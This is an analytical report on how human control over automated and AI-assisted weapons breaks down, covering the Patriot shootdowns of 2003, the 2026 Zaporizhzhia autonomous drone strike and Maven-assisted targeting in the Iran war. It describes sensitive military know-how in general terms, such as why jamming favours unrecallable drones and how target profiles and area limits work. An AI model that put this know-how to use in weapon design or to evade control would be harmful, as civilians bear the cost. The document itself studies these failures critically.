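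The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, which shared information with American investigators. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Tornado's flight path had matched the software's criteria for identifying such missiles, which were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

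The battery then tried to identify the object using identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but it received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that it had answered any IFF signal during the mission.

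All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted identification signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may be why the battery lacked the codes, and it certainly left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. A power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too, but the board still thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

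The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, but if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

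Accounts differ on whether the battery was in automatic mode. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says it was semi-autonomous and an operator approved the shot. Hawley, writing about both shootdowns, blames the Army's decision to switch to automatic mode. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, which fits Scharre's version better. It also calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it was operating apart from its headquarters.

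### The loss of the F/A-18

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by putting launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before any shot.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the others seem more credible. The command centre ordered two missiles launched, and they killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant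 Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account of the same minutes, in which electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile, found nothing there and locked on to the F/A-18. Scharre, however, says that investigators never established why the interceptor hit the aircraft.

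Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, mentions a mechanism that might reconcile the two accounts. When several Patriot radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the false missile track came from a real jet, and the agreement between the two batteries was very weak evidence of a missile because their radars had created the error together.

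An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would face discipline. By then, the Air Force had barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so this effectively took the Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots had to stop.

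In a third incident, a few days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired on the battery, causing no casualties. The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site.

### What Hawley found about the crews

In 2004, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory investigated. Hawley thinks no one can reliably keep a crew alert in those conditions. People monitor machines badly when nothing happens for hours, and the better the machine has worked, the less they check it. They also lose track of the details, so when something goes wrong, they notice late and have to work out the situation before they can do anything useful.

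Hawley argues that automation requires more expertise from operators, whereas the Army had assumed it would require less. After 1991, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Training consisted largely of "rote drills" that qualified people to join the duty rota, and crews learned to trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

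Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything. Hawley may have been inclined to find the causes he had predicted, but the British board reached a similar view about the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had completed their training, but it covered generic threats and didn't focus on spotting false alarms. Hawley also admits that his field is good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but poor at predicting when or how often they will make them.

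After 2003 the Army added scenarios like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught crews how to question the software's labels. But Hawley found in 2017 that the courses were not much longer, that crews moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that tests of new software produced similar incidents, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Where the control loop broke

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson set out STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as a way of analysing accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. In STAMP, a controller keeps a process within safety constraints, and an accident means that this control has failed. The controller works from a picture of the process, sends commands that change the process, and gets feedback from sensors.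 This loop can fail even when each component behaves as its designers intended.

One safety constraint on the Patriot battery was that it must not fire at friendly aircraft. The crew and the classification software together formed the controller.

| Part of the loop | In the Tornado case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Radar and IFF | The radar tracked the aircraft, but IFF got no reply |
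| Picture of the situation | The symbol on the display | Wrong: it showed an incoming anti-radiation missile |
| Rules for deciding | Software criteria, rules of engagement, training | The crew followed them, but they were too broad |
| Command | Launch | Worked as intended |
| Later feedback | The aircraft's changing flight path | Came too late, because the crew had fired |
| Outside check | Battalion headquarters | Reachable only through another battery's radio |

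The loop first failed at the IFF check. An aircraft may not reply because it is an enemy or because it is a friend with broken equipment, but both the software and the crew treated the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. Nothing afterwards corrected this mistake. The crew probably met the speed condition, since they had about a minute in which they could have held fire, but they had no information that gave them a reason to.

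Scharre describes the accident as the failure of three independent safeguards: the software's identification of the target, IFF and the human operator. The British findings suggest that these safeguards depended on each other. The software used the absence of an IFF reply as one criterion for identifying a hostile missile, and the operators relied on the symbol that the software displayed. Three checks that each fail once in a hundred times will all fail together once in a million times if they are independent, but once in a hundred if one silent transponder defeats all three. Adding a human operator therefore gives much less protection if the operator sees only the software's classification of the target.

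Several recommendations aimed to improve the feedback that aircrews and Patriot crews received. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give Patriot crews evidence of identity that did not depend on a transponder. It also wanted operators to have more control over the battery.

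### Normal accidents and high reliability

Some researchers doubt that such repairs can ever be enough. Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose work Hill and Gerras cite, called accidents "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot observe. In a tightly coupled system, each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

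Scharre retells Perrow's best-known example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

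Tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation, so adding rules does not solve the problem. Tight coupling requires central authority because trouble spreads quickly, while complexity requires people on the spot who understand the equipment and can depart from procedure. Perrow concluded that accidents in systems with both properties are rare but inevitable.

Even a very low error rate can produce mistaken shots when there are enough chances for error. Sixty Patriot batteries and 41,000 sorties made up to 2.46 million possible pairings of a battery with a friendly flight. If one pairing in a million led to a mistaken shot, two or three would be expected over the war, and two occurred. The error rate per actual encounter must have been higher, because most batteries never saw most flights. The rate per engagement was far higher still, since two of the Patriots' eleven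 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some groups run dangerous, complex technology for years with very few accidents. Their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. These organisations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank, and study small failures before they grow. They also centralise or delegate authority as the situation demands, which is an answer to Perrow's dilemma. Hawley accepts that such organisations exist but says Patriot units did not meet their standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

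Ding objects that many of these studies looked at work such as peacetime flying, where safety did not have to compete with fighting. He also doubts that better crews would have saved the Tornado, given how little time and information they had. Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one, because ghost tracks were a surprising interaction between radars, while much of what went wrong with the Tornado was already known. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it. Tests had also shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected this nor told its operators.

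Ding blames the way armies buy software. Officials set the requirements first, contractors build to them, and soldiers try the result only when major changes have become too expensive. His example is an earlier Patriot failure in 1991, when a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Engineers knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

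This explanation is persuasive for the Tornado, but the general theory has less support because all four of Ding's cases are American and the only success involved software for planning flights out of Kabul. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asks governments to think about failures that nobody anticipated, and the Patriot record suggests that they should also fix failures that someone has already reported.

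### How much damage a failure does before people can stop it

Scharre accepts that failures will happen and considers a weapon's "damage potential", the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before people can correct it. This depends on the warhead, the surroundings, the rate of fire, the ammunition, the range and the time until someone intervenes. An autonomous weapon can therefore be more dangerous than one that needs approval for each shot, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

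Suppose a weapon makes a wrong attack every 10 seconds and someone stops it after a minute. It makes 6 wrong attacks. If a hundred weapons share the fault and all encounter the conditions that trigger it, they make 600 in the same minute. In general,

wrong attacks = number of weapons × (time until stopped ÷ time between attacks)

until the ammunition runs out. With only four missiles each, the hundred weapons would stop at 400. With plenty of ammunition and a stop order that took five minutes to reach them, they would make 3,000.

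Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its operator already has in mind, while an Israeli Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both would mistake the same civilian radar for a military one, the Harpy would be far more likely to come across it. Each can hit only one target, but a reusable drone with the same sensor and several missiles could repeat the error until it ran out of missiles.

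Part of the delay before someone intervenes is the time it takes to learn that something is wrong. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down the F/A-18 knew for certain what they had hit. An operator who approves each shot can prevent a second mistake only after recognising the first. A correction made without understanding the fault may also fail. The standby order issued after the Tornado's loss was meant to give commanders a second look, but the F/A-18 was shot down while that order was in force.

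Scharre also argues that identical weapons repeat the same mistake, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misjudge a situation in the same way at once. This is probably true in general, but Patriot crews had learned the same drills and looked at the same kind of display. Two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake about one aircraft within seconds.

A malfunction in a single weapon can kill more people than a fault shared by many. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise and killed nine soldiers, three times the number killed in the two Patriot shootdowns. In slides published by NSI (2018), Scharre lists the "runaway gun" alongside failures replicated across many systems. One gun's range and ammunition limit the harm it can do, and stopping it ends the danger, but stopping one Patriot battery leaves the same broad criteria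 in place in the others.

### When the faulty part is a learned model

After the Tornado was shot down, investigators could see which of the Patriot's criteria the aircraft had met and conclude that the criteria were too broad. A neural network has no written criteria to inspect. It learns how to tell targets apart from large numbers of examples, and even its designers may be unable to say why it chose a label. Scharre cites an experiment in which image classifiers were more than 99.6 per cent confident that pictures resembling static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects. Operators can learn to expect a machine to confuse a jet with a missile, but they cannot learn to expect mistakes like these.

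*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why testing may miss failures in AI weapons. A learned model's performance can fall sharply outside the conditions of its training, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. The paper describes a weapon trained on landscapes from around the world but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers adjust it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, where nobody has checked it. Its performance may also drift after deployment, so test results can go out of date.

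Testers would also need about three million independent trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that an error occurs less than once in a million encounters. Simulators can run that many, but the trials are poor evidence of how a system will perform in battle unless they resemble battlefield conditions, and an enemy will look for conditions that they left out. Systems that follow written rules need just as many trials, but engineers can also inspect the rules. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that anyone can yet inspect a neural network conclusively.

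A learned model might still have recognised the Tornado. With enough radar recordings of jets and missiles, it could have learned differences that the Patriot's broad criteria ignored, and engineers could have tested it on thousands of recorded friendly flights before the war. But it would not have fixed the silent transponder or the missing radio equipment, and a crew trained to trust the display would have had even less chance of working out why a label was wrong.

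Repairs would also be harder to check. Engineers who narrow one written criterion can usually tell which other decisions the change affects. Retraining a network to correct one mistake can alter its behaviour elsewhere, so engineers would need to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. If an army then updated every battery at once, any new fault would reach all of them. It could update a few batteries first and compare their labels with those of the rest, but most batteries would then keep the known fault for longer.

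## The drone that selected its own target in Zaporizhzhia in 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, and killed three civilians. On 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone had no pilot and that its software chose the final target. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, whereas investigators of the Patriot shootdowns could question the crews. Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo published *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* in August.

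### The strike

The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft that carries explosives and destroys itself in the attack. Russia builds it cheaply from plywood and simple parts, and it can fly up to 40 kilometres. The ordinary version has an operator and a radio link, while the AI version, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), has only a camera and an onboard computer.

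Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises how the newspaper's Ukrainian sources think the weapon works. An operator programs it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. When the drone gets close, its software looks for a type of object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone towards it. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal.

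The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

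The first official account gave a different location and death toll. Ivan Fedorov, who heads the regional administration, said the drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars there, killing two people and injuring nine. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, which reported his statement, puts the attack in the afternoon. The third victim presumably died later. The two locations are harder to reconcile, unless the building stands beside the station. Some reports may have mixed up separate attacks, because 24 Канал's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (2026) had already reported three people wounded at a petrol station before ten that morning. The location matters because the drone could have hit the object its software selected if it reached the station, but not if it hit a wall on the way.

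### What the wreckage shows

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision. It costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia recognised the module from the newspaper's photographs and told reporters that it does not sell it in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with it.

The module alone does not prove that a drone selects its own targets. UNITED24 Media reported in 2025 that Russia was already using the Jetson Orin for "terminal targeting" in the V2U and in a Shahed, a larger long-range attack drone. In terminal targeting, the computer guides the drone on the last stretch of its flight, and an operator may have already picked the target by then.

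The missing antenna is more informative, since it means nobody could have steered the drone by radio. But a drone without an antenna might fly to a fixed point, as many cruise missiles do, without selecting a target. The main evidence that the drone selected its own target is therefore its code, which the Ukrainian specialists say listed the kinds of objects it had learned to recognise and attack. Leaving the code unencrypted was careless, given that another AI Molniya, which Ukraine shot down, carried a circuit meant to blow it up if anyone opened the cover.

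It is less clear which drone the code came from. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. But the reporters photographed modules in two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says the chips Ukraine analysed came from drones that had not exploded. The fatal drone was probably the same type, since it flew silently in the same group, but that is an inference.

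The code also shows only what the drone could do. If it hit the wall before its camera found a propane tank, it was still only navigating and had not selected a target. Investigators have published no record of its last seconds that would settle this. The Ukrainian account is convincing about the kind of weapon Russia used, but less convincing about whether this drone had selected a target.

The drone probably navigated by matching its camera's view against images of the terrain along its route, loaded before launch. This let its computer work out where it was and correct its course without a satellite signal, which jammers also block. In an interview quoted by Gwara Media (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said such a drone doesn't need a specific target either. He said an operator can, for example, give it a description of a warehouse,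 send it in some direction and order it to attack the first one it sees.

Terrain images might also help explain the crash. An image taken from above shows where a building is but may not show its height, and a drone with a single camera has no separate sensor to measure the distance to a wall.

### What the UN and the Red Cross had confirmed

The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC made their joint appeal for limits on autonomous weapons the day after the newspaper's report. According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS, the two organisations had not confirmed any use of these weapons in battle. That remark is not part of the quoted appeal, although UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls* also refers to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones.

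Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield", according to an AFP story in Al-Monitor (2026). The contradiction probably comes from differing definitions. The ICRC's definition is broad enough to include ships' defensive guns, while the doubts seem to concern fully autonomous AI drones. AFP added that experts knew of no confirmed case in which such weapons had directly targeted people.

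The drone killed three people, but even if every detail of the Ukrainian account is right, it did not cross the "moral red line" of the joint appeal, because its software was looking for propane tanks. The claim that the strike was the first is narrow. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

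### In what sense anyone lost control

One reading is that the weapon did roughly what its makers wanted, acting on delegated authority. The operators chose the station, and the software only had to find the most explosive thing there. Russia was attacking petrol stations all over Ukraine at the time, mostly with piloted drones. Ukrnafta (2026), a Ukrainian fuel company, counted more than 30 of its stations destroyed in the first seven months of the year, and the governor of Sumy region told Kyiv Independent (2026) of 13 attacks on stations there in June alone. Beskrestnov says that Russia had also sent AI-driven V2U drones against stations in Kharkiv in May. If this reading is correct, the Russian army kept control of what it cared about, and the main wrong is the decision to attack places where civilians buy fuel. A pilot with the same orders might have killed as many people or more, and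 so might a successful hit on a propane tank.

The explosion was also a technical failure, because the drone hit a wall before reaching its target. The fault seems to have been in flying, so better object recognition would not have prevented it. A person steering by video could also have hit the building, but might have seen it in time or called off the attack after seeing people below.

A third explanation is that the people who launched the drone did not know what it would hit and accepted that. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia since May, so the army was trying out experimental software over an inhabited city. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, Beskrestnov reported that Russia had begun to use them there "en masse" (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). An army that sends half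 a dozen such drones at a petrol station can expect some to fail, and cannot know where they will do so.

This account seems to best explain how control was missing, and it is compatible with the first. The commanders directed the attack, but they could not foresee where each drone would explode and had no way to stop it. The error explains why the three people died at that wall, but not why a drone nobody could recall was flying past an apartment building. Only Russian records, such as the mission file and the results of earlier tests, could show how much the commanders knew about the risk.

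Ukraine has reasons to take similar risks. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said its forces were using Russian-occupied Crimea to test systems that select targets independently. No deaths from those tests were publicly known by late August.

### Why jamming favours drones that nobody can recall

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. The defender has a large advantage near the target because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator is 20 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is one kilometre away, and both transmit with equal power over open ground, the jammer's signal is 20² = 400 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Hills and buildings weaken the operator's signal further, because a drone often drops behind them as it descends towards its target. The link therefore tends to fail when the pilot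 needs it most, in the last part of the flight.

Removing the link altogether goes further than letting the computer finish an attack. It also helps the attacker by making the drone hard to detect. Ukrainian soldiers and civilians carry devices that detect drones by their radio signals. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," Beskrestnov warned. People near the front would have noticed the change quickly, because they had less time to take cover.

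The radio link also carries the order to abort. If the drone flew 30 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, both assumed figures, the flight took 18 minutes, far longer than the minute or so that the Patriot crew had. An operator who learned after five minutes that families were queuing at the station would have had time to decide to abort, but no way to send the order. The drone's owners also could not have programmed it to turn back if the signal failed, because it had no signal from the start. After launch, only the Ukrainian side could have prevented the harm, by shooting the drone down or getting people away from the place where it fell. Around that time, interceptor crews shot down an AI Molniya over Zaporizhzhia for the first time, as Ukrainian officials announced by 9 July.

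Jamming makes autonomy attractive, but an army can avoid jamming without giving up the ability to call a drone back. A drone can receive its pilot's commands through a trailing optical fibre, which radio jammers can't affect. Beskrestnov says Russia is already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, and the drone still needs a trained pilot, which may be why armies want both fibre-optic and autonomous drones.

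A drone that selects its own target could carry a small receiver that only listens for a coded order to abort. The receiver would transmit nothing, so detectors would still miss the drone. Jamming could block the order, but the attacker would then be no worse off than without a receiver. The receiver would add some expense and weight, and the enemy might steal the code. These drawbacks are modest for an army that wants to be able to call off an attack, but not for one that sees little value in that ability.

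The incentive to remove the pilot will probably grow. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's view that Russia now uses AI on ordinary Molniyas on every part of the front, and that Shahed drones will eventually get it too. He expects jamming to cover all of Russia in time, so Ukraine's long-range drones will also need to navigate without satellites. An army can use AI for navigation, though, and still have a person choose the target.

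### Kargu-2 and Harpy

An attack by a drone with no one piloting it had been reported before Zaporizhzhia. In March 2021, a panel of experts that monitors the UN arms embargo on Libya reported that a year earlier, forces of the government in Tripoli had used drones to pursue the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The drones included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that the drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops and their convoys, and that autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to an operator.

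The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not identify an attack in which the drone had selected its own target, or anyone who had died in one. News headlines nevertheless reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel's phrase "remotely engaged" could even mean that a pilot was in control. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. A Kargu-2 also has a radio link, so its wreckage would look much the same whether or not someone was controlling it. The evidence in Zaporizhzhia is considerably better because the antenna was missing.

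Harpy, the Israeli drone that Scharre compared with the HARM missile, has been on sale since the 1990s. It flies to an area, circles while it searches for radar signals of a type stored in its memory, and dives at the source. The people who launch it don't need to know in advance which radar it will hit, or whether the area has one.

| | Harpy | Kargu-2 in Libya | AI Molniya in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
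| What it looks for | Radar signals | Objects in a camera picture | Objects in a camera picture, such as propane tanks |
| Where it looks | A wide area, for over two and a half hours | Not known | Around a place its operators chose |
| Recall after launch | None in the original version | Possible while the radio link works | None |
| Evidence that it attacked autonomously | It is how the weapon works | Suggested but not established | Strong for the type, weaker for the fatal drone |

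Harpy searches a larger area for longer than the Molniya probably did, yet it has caused less alarm, partly because its target profile is narrow. Few civilian objects send out the same signals as an air-defence radar, and armies usually keep such radars away from crowds, whereas propane tanks stand in places that civilians visit every day. But a radar signal contains no information about who is near the radar, so Harpy will attack a radar that an army has parked beside a hospital.

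### Limits set before launch

Limits on what type of target a weapon can attack, and on where and for how long it can operate, work even if nobody can recall it. According to Northeast Herald, the heads of the UN and the ICRC asked governments in 2023 to limit where, when and for how long autonomous weapons may operate.

A simple calculation shows how much the area matters. Suppose the software mistakes one in every 1,000 objects it examines for a propane tank. If it examines *n* objects and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

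1 − 0.999ⁿ

Over farmland the drone might examine 5 objects in a square kilometre, with about a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaken identity. In a city it might examine 100, and the chance rises to 9.5 per cent. If its operators restrict the search to a tenth of a square kilometre around the station, it examines about 10 objects and the chance falls to 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a strict limit on area can offset most of the added risk of mistaken identity in a city.

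A time limit works in a similar way. A drone that is allowed to search for only ten minutes has little time to encounter anything its users did not expect, and one that disarms itself afterwards does not stay dangerous the way an old mine does.

These limits protect people less in a city. The operators in Zaporizhzhia seem to have restricted the area tightly, to a single station, and the flight cannot have lasted long. But customers come and go every few minutes, so even after a short flight, the people at the station would be a different group from the one the operators had seen, if they had looked at all. Accurate target recognition does not protect these people, because a drone that correctly identifies a propane tank will still kill whoever is filling a car beside it.

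A target profile also limits only what the drone aims at, not where it crashes. In a city, the drone can hit walls, cables or trees, often with people below. Engineers could reduce this danger by keeping the warhead unarmed until the drone is inside the permitted area and has recognised its target. A drone that hit an apartment building on the way would then be much less likely to explode, though a falling drone that weighs several kilograms can still kill someone.

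All of this assumes that commanders want to spare civilians. The settings that can keep a drone away from a petrol station can also send it to one, and according to the Ukrainian account, Russian operators used them that way in Zaporizhzhia.

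## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and within hours an American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Nobody could have recalled the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia, but in Iran software only proposed targets, and American rules required people to approve each one before anyone fired. If that approval gave people real control over the strikes, someone should have caught the mistake.

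### How Maven turns data into proposed targets

The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that in 2017 began using AI to search drone video for people and vehicles. Google worked on the programme but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. More than 100,000 personnel now use the system, according to Harper (2026).

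For a fixed site such as a naval depot, the process starts with a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries a Washington Post investigation. Maven compares these entries with satellite images, other classified intelligence and public material such as social media posts. Some of its AI models do one narrow job, like detecting objects in an image. Maven uses this information to propose sites to attack, give their coordinates and rank them by importance. It then matches each site with an available weapon and helps assess the damage after the strike.

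Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes how people approve targets, using a procedure older than Maven. A commander asks for options, and intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools. A specialist picks weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to the units. A three-star officer usually gives the approval, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. Maven speeds up several of these steps but doesn't replace the approval. However, the lawyer and the commander mostly see information passed on from earlier steps, so if the file describes a target as a naval facility, they have little reason to ask whether children are there.

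Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them easier to operate, since most of Maven's functions are older than language models. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scans and summarises documents. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, which is probably a loose description of what the whole system did. Even if Claude only summarises documents, it can affect a targeting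 decision by leaving out a mention of a school.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Defense One (2026) reported from military fact sheets. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, or roughly 400 a day after the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the war, announced the total in a video quoted by DefenseScoop. He said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

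Approval is much harder to speed up if the reviewer has to check the targets. One person reviewing 1,000 targets a day would have about 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. If a team needed two hours to compare old and new satellite images, search public sources and read the file, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours of work. Finishing in a day would require 84 teams working round the clock, or 252 teams working eight-hour shifts. These staffing figures are illustrative and do not describe how Central Command was organised.

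An army does not have to do all its checking on the day of the attack. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that planning against these targets had taken months and in some cases years, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. In general,

teams at work = targets × hours per check ÷ hours available

and the answer changes a great deal with the time available.

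| What the teams check | Targets | Time for each | Hours available | Teams at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, on the first day | 1,000 | 2 hours | 24 | 84 |
| Everything, in the month before | 1,000 | 2 hours | 720 | 3 |
| A recent satellite image, in the last two days | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 48 | 4 |
| A later day's new targets, on that day | 400 | 2 hours | 24 | 34 |

On these assumptions, a few teams could have checked every first-day target thoroughly in advance and looked at a recent image of each one just before the attack. Checking targets is harder on later days, because some only appear once a war has started.

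The staff time that Maven saves could also go towards the checking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that with Maven, 20 people in an Army corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. At three people each, 252 teams would need 756 people, well under half the number saved. Finding them might be difficult. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it.

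### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its building had once been part of that base. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 175 deaths.

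According to The New York Times, a preliminary American military inquiry found that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, which still labelled the building a military target. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. These findings are consistent, since the missile seems to have gone where the officers sent it. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the White House rejected its report. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, although Cooper conceded on 19 May that the strike "correlated" with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

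The people who could have saved the school had years to act, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times investigation, people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

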